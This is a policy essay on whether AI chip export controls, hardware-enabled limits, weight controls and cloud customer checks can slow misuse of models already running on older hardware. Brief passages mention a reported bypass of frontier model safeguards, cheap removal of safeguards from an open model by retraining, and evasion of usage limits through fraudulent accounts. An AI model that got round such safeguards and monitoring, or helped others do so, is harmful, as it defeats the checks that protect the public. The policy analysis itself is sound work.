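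Intelligence agencies have traditionally stockpiled software flaws that nobody else knows about. The think tank IAPS expects those stockpiles to lose value as more people find the same flaws. But a state with enough chips could train and run specialised systems that search a particular target's software on demand, which a lone attacker couldn't do. This is one of IAPS's reasons for keeping export controls.

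### Harms that need many copies

Reading text for mass surveillance takes less compute than one might expect, though mass surveillance is often the first example given of a harm that needs a huge amount of inference. Suppose a government wanted a model to read 5,000 tokens of messages a day from each of a billion people. At the speed DeepSeek published for V4.1 Flash, about 2,200 Ascend 950s at full load could do it. A model of R1's size would need around 95,000 H20s. China has enough chips for either.

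Assigning each of 1.4 billion citizens a personal agent that works around the clock, however, would take between 28 million and 300 million H20s, on the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for a million agents. Gupta and Reddie note that much of today's surveillance, including systems exported to countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, uses no language model.

Military uses range from tiny models to very large services. Ukraine's forces run models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. The models run on NVIDIA boards that Gupta and Reddie describe as roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. If that comparison refers to arithmetic speed, each board has a TPP of about 1,100, below every threshold for data-centre chips in the October 2023 rules. An army can therefore run many copies of these small models without advanced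 chips. Using large models to analyse intelligence or plan operations across a whole military takes far more computing.

Automated research depends on chips more than any of these do. A laboratory needs chips to run the agents and more chips to run the experiments they design. It also gains most from the newest model, which is usually the largest. Economic competition depends on chips in a similar way but on a larger scale, since an AI company with weaker chips pays more to serve each customer.

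| Harm | Inference needed | Does older hardware suffice? | Does a chip limit delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's cyberattack on a weak target | One copy, for hours or days | Yes | Only by delaying the training of open models |
| Help for one person with a dangerous biological protocol | One copy, for hours | Yes | Only by delaying training, and hardly at all for small specialised models |
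| Searching well-defended software for new flaws | Hundreds or thousands of long runs | Partly | Yes, for groups short of chips |
| Target recognition on drones | One very small model per drone | Yes | Hardly |
| Reading a whole population's messages | Thousands to about 100,000 chips | Yes, for a state with a large stock | Slightly |
| A full-time agent watching every citizen | Tens of millions of chips or more | No | Yes |
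| Automated research | Many agents, plus chips for experiments | Partly | Yes |
| Competition in AI services | Enough for millions of customers | For chat, yes; for agents, at a higher cost | Yes |

### Whether a delay is worth having

For the first two harms in the table, the case for chip controls is that they delay the harm. *The LLM Mirage*, by two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that policymakers have relied too heavily on compute. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing went into it. Biden's order, for example, set a threshold in training operations, although the harms it named depend on what a model can do and who uses it. Such a threshold misses small, dangerous systems and catches large, harmless ones.

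Gupta and Reddie also blame the policy's instability on the lack of a clear definition of "weaponization." Nobody had specified which uses the rules were meant to prevent, so the administration could approve H200 sales to China in December 2025 without showing that the misuse risk had changed. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponization by intent and demonstrated capability, and having CAISI run continuous tests of specific dangerous tasks. If a test showed that mid-range GPUs were enough for one of those tasks, the Commerce Department would update its thresholds.

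Some of Gupta and Reddie's evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite R1 as proof that developers can train excellent models on export-compliant chips, but the H800s that DeepSeek used had the H100's full speed for AI arithmetic. Drone models show that compute limits miss some weapons, but they are weak evidence on whether such limits slow the spread of general models that can hack. Gupta and Reddie argue only that thresholds are a poor substitute for testing, and "do not claim that compute is irrelevant".

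Heim and Pilz argue that delay gives defenders time to prepare. Cheaper training eventually lets others reproduce a dangerous capability that a leading developer has discovered. Until then, the leading company can warn the government and use its better model to build defences, while the government prepares for the capability to spread. Heim and Pilz call this time the critical period. Leading developers can also use their larger budgets to run more copies for defence. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for the same reason, and Lambert, who opposes broad limits on open models, considers a delay of 6 to 18 months a blessing.

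Chip controls lengthen that period only for open models that Chinese laboratories train, and perhaps by only a few months. They do not delay open models from American companies such as OpenAI or NVIDIA.

In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can help, because an old capability becomes less useful as defenders fix the flaws it can find. The Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An open model that arrives half a year later has fewer easy flaws to find in software its owners keep up to date.

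Many owners of industrial control systems are slow to install patches. In a survey cited by IAPS, only 15% of organisations running these systems installed patches at least monthly, and in most sectors they did so quarterly or less often. If defenders find a flaw in the first month, the supplier fixes it in the second, and a power company installs the fix three months later, the process takes five months, about as long as the lag. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw. The average time from the disclosure of a flaw to its confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours by April 2026.

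Heim and Pilz warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may have such an advantage that even a better model doesn't help defenders. They want governments to prepare measures for such capabilities in advance, including tighter control over access to compute. Those measures could delay harm from a large general model but would do little against a small specialised one that a university laboratory could train.

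## Controls that do not depend on leading-edge chips

Limits on new chip sales do not affect someone who already runs an open model on an A100 or a gaming card. Other controls target memory and chip factories, model weights, or the people who use models. Most would delay future chips or models, and only a few would affect model copies already running.

### Memory and chip-making tools

Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip generates a model's answers, so BIS could set its thresholds by bandwidth as well as arithmetic speed. It has partly done so through the H20 licence requirement of April 2025 and the bandwidth ceiling in its January 2026 policy. The diffusion rule of January 2025 would also have required sellers notifying BIS of certain shipments to state the chips' memory bandwidth, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.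 Somala's case for banning the H20 also supports this approach, since it rests on how well that chip runs models.

Gaming cards are the main difficulty for a memory bandwidth threshold. Four RTX 4090Ds, which NVIDIA designed to be legal to sell in China, have a combined 96 GB of memory and about 4 TB/s of bandwidth, the same as one H20. A threshold low enough to cover the 4090D would cover a good part of the gaming market. Supporters can reply that the cards are a poor substitute for an H20. If each card holds a quarter of a model's layers, the cards process a user's token one after another, so that user gets only the speed of a single card. A threshold would therefore still make large services harder to build, but it would not affect chips already sold.

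Limits on high-bandwidth memory and chip-making tools restrict how many accelerators Chinese companies can make. The United States, Europe and Japan produce 89% of the value added in chip-making equipment, according to *Beyond Chips*, a review of pending bills by the think tank American Action Forum. One of these bills, the bipartisan MATCH Act, would stop restricted companies from buying tools through subsidiaries or front companies and would press allies to adopt the same rules.

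Strict controls may also push China to build its own industry faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theory model in which this happens, but in which lenient controls let evasion continue. Huawei's memory supply offers some evidence for both strict and lenient controls, since the company is short now but Epoch AI expects it to close much of the gap with NVIDIA by 2028. Under either policy, the Ascend chips already in Chinese data centres would keep running.

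### Functions built into chips

A chip could also carry functions that report where it is, count how much work it does, or stop it when a licence runs out. Location reporting is the closest to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, and Congress is negotiating it as part of the annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for covered chips exported, re-exported or transferred abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's text and points out that on-site audits alone could satisfy it.

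In the strictest version, a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a maximum distance. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and light takes at least 17 milliseconds to make the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is at most 750 km away and cannot be in China. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because busy networks also cause delays. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

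The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA staff had told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nothing is in writing, and NVIDIA did not comment. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding the chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

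Rehman's main criticism is that the audits would be "periodic" rather than random, so an owner could move chips back before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department could fix this by choosing surprise visits or the timed signal. But even a perfect location check would not show what a chip is running. It also would not find a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen, because the chip's owner has no reason to install the software.

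Other designs would limit the chip's use directly. In one, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each has an allowance that falls as the chip calculates. Only a signed licence can refill it. When the allowance reaches zero, the block switches off circuits the chip needs. Each block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

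Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development, and another 4 years for the chips to become widespread. If a chip company started now, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari also estimates that the few countries that dominate advanced chip-making, and can therefore impose such functions, may lose that dominance between 2032 and 2036.

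A state could also open a chip and disable the blocks. Ansari replies that no laboratory could do this to thousands of chips one by one, and that inspectors only need to be able to see the damage afterwards, much as in nuclear inspections. A harder objection to answer is that few governments would accept chips that Washington can turn off. China was already suspicious of the H20 in 2025. Some researchers propose requiring a majority of governments to approve any shutdown, but none has worked out the details.

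### The chips already installed

These limits need circuits that a software update cannot add, so they would cover only new chips. The estimate that new chips take four years to spread is a rough guide to how long existing chips will matter to large companies. Old chips last longer than that, as the A100s from 2020 show, but they become a small part of the total. If the world's AI arithmetic capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would supply about 2% of it after four years, even if every one still worked. That share would hardly matter in competition between large AI services, but it would still amount to millions of chips, and a hacker needs a few dozen at most.

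In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest a census of existing data-centre chips, followed by a registry, inspections and the recall of some chips for refitting. They expect the census to be fairly easy because a few multinational companies own most of the chips. It would be much harder in China, where smugglers have brought in perhaps a million chips.

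They would probably exempt gaming cards, because recalling them is impractical and no one could quietly buy enough to build a large cluster. They accept that criminals could use the cards to run and fine-tune models, but expect that criminals won't have the weights of powerful models. That expectation was reasonable if the strongest models stayed closed, but not when anyone can download a model that trails the frontier by six to ten months.

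### Limits on weights

The diffusion rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, would have required a licence to export the closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, about double the largest training run of the time. It would also have covered models that foreign companies trained on controlled American chips. The argument for such a rule is that one leaked model could eliminate frontier developers' entire lead.

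The rule exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open model. Each strong open release would have freed more closed models from control. Regulators presumably saw little point in restricting capabilities that people could already download, but these exemptions meant that the rule could not slow the spread of models to older hardware.

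In June 2026, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited their cyber abilities and a reported way around their safeguards, according to American Action Forum. Anthropic had to withdraw both models on 12 June, and they returned on 1 July, Lawfare reports. The episode shows that a government can quickly cut off a model that runs on its developer's servers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 that same month, and no government could have withdrawn it once people had downloaded it. Such restrictions also cost American companies sales and may send their customers to Chinese models.

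China may do more to slow the spread, since its developers publish most of the best open models. In October 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would not restrict open models already released, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, copies already downloaded would keep working.

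The committee's comment comes from a 20 November report by its Republican chairman and the chairman of the House's China committee. They warn that a company can download a Chinese model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, which makes the model far harder to trace than equipment. They also say anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

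The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). This is one of the few measures that would apply to models already in use, whatever chip they run on, because it restricts users. The chairmen are concerned about American dependence on Chinese technology. Their ban would affect only users who obey it, so it would not stop criminals.

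Restricting the use of Chinese models would disrupt some companies. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and thinks replacing one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Neither company pays the Chinese developers, so a regulator could not use spending figures to find out which companies use the models.

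The chairmen propose building American models that companies can download and adapt. Congress is also considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). These measures might reduce dependence on China, but better American open models would also run on old A100s and gaming cards everywhere, including China.

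### Keeping rivals from learning from frontier models

American developers and the House chairmen also want to make distillation harder. Companies can check who their customers are, limit how much each can use, and hide the model's reasoning. OpenAI, for instance, gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, so a rival cannot train a student model on the full text, as DeepSeek did with the reasoning of its own model, R1.

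Usage limits depend on the provider knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 50 requests a minute. If that were the only limit, one account would need about six months to make the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to MiniMax, but a hundred accounts would need two days. The House chairmen say that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts, as one would expect of a company trying to get around such a limit.

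Access limits may help most against large campaigns like those Anthropic described, which used millions of exchanges to copy agent and coding skills. They are less useful against copying on a small scale, because s1 learned to reason well from only 1,000 examples and no company can reliably block a thousand questions. Even where access limits work, they can only delay future student models, since a student that has finished training no longer needs its teacher.

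### Checks on cloud customers and on each request

The remote-access rule of November 2026 already makes operators responsible for large Chinese customers. A broader version would require every cloud company to verify its customers' identity and purpose, as banks do. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American providers to identify foreign customers, until President Trump revoked it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would write control over remote access into law.

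Customer checks let a cloud provider stop a model that is already running on its chips, even old ones, by closing the account. The usual way to evade these checks is to split the work. Ansari's hardware paper cites a calculation that a training run the size of BLOOM's could be hidden as 58 runs of 10^22 operations each. Inference is even easier to split. Providers could share customer information, as banks do to catch money laundering, but a customer can still move to a country that doesn't take part.

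Ansari's two papers each rate how ready 20 such mechanisms are, the first for hardware and the second for inference. The table gives examples from both, and some mechanisms have versions in more than one row.

| Readiness | Hardware | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Export controls, inspections, cloud billing records, power monitoring | 15 of the 20, including customer identification, usage limits and output filters |
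| Near-term | Location checks in software, chip registries, identity checks by cloud companies | Proof from secure hardware of which model produced an answer |
| Needs research | Counting operations on the chip, off-switches, proof of how a model was trained | Mathematical proof that a given model produced an answer |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' approval | Monitoring the energy used by each request |

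The 15 mechanisms are less impressive than they look. Ansari rates an inference mechanism as usable if a major provider already sells its basic components, so the rating doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on it. The evidence comes from four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) and is of little use for judging the Chinese and other hosts that serve many open models. The ratings are also one person's judgement, although a second rater checked seven of them and agreed on five.

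Ansari then assesses the 20 mechanisms against different opponents. Thirteen are adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources and three against a state. Against a state that runs the model itself, none is adequate and 17 fail outright, because the state can leave out the filters and logs. Retraining the weights also removes any safeguard inside the model, although a separate filter on the provider's servers can still work.

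Monitoring each request also raises a privacy problem. Ansari compares such monitoring to surveillance of communications and notes that secure hardware could let a provider prove some facts about a request without revealing its text.

A model running on someone's own machine has no provider to do any of this. Ansari proposes falling back on hardware controls. But the functions that could limit a chip's use are years away, only new chips would have them, and gaming cards would probably be exempt. Neither kind of control therefore covers an open model running on a card its owner already has.

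### Large clusters or several layers

*Trump’s H200 Chip Shift Exposes the Real Battleground in the AI Race*, by Hsu, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that trained models can run on less advanced hardware if there is enough of it, which weakens chip limits. Hsu would stop fighting over individual chips and concentrate controls on advanced training systems, very large clusters, and military, surveillance or intelligence uses. He would also set standards for the use of foreign models in sensitive settings.

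*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, proposes three layers of control. Governments would limit the computing power available for training powerful models, restrict which requests people can make of a model and at what scale, and verify who uses frontier systems through the cloud. The article argues that a rival would find it much harder to get around all three than one or two. Allied governments would need to act together, but it also criticizes American policy as too erratic for allies to plan around.

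The layered argument works only if a rival has to get through every layer. That is true of a rival who wants to use a closed frontier model, but one who downloads an open model skips the second and third layers, and the first matters only if it delayed the model's training. Hsu's plan works better for open models, because large clusters are few and easy to find, and old chips are weakest at training.

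Hsu's explanation of why chips matter less is weaker. He writes that China is now constrained mainly by electricity, data centres and the ability to build large systems, rather than by access to a particular chip. But DeepSeek's wait for Ascend chips suggests that chip access still matters, and China's power supply is growing fast. Hsu's plan would also give up the leverage that chip limits provide over large services, and his controls on military and surveillance uses would require knowing what a Chinese data centre is doing.

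### Preparing for capabilities that will spread anyway

Defensive measures protect the target of an attack, so they work whatever chip the attacker uses. They include sharing information about threats, patching software faster, and giving defenders early access to the best models. One group of the House chairmen's recommendations covers these measures, and AISI, like Heim and Pilz, treats the delay before open models catch up as time to prepare.

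Breaches in South Korea show the harm that a lack of preparation can do. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, says the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Export controls on new chips could not have stopped that model from running, but the NCSC's findings in Britain suggest that better defences might have helped.

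The main objection is that many organisations are slow to patch their systems. Aarne and Petrie reply, much as Heim and Pilz do, that those with the most computing power will continue to have better models than attackers and can use them for defence. But better models help an organisation such as a small water company only if someone installs the fixes.
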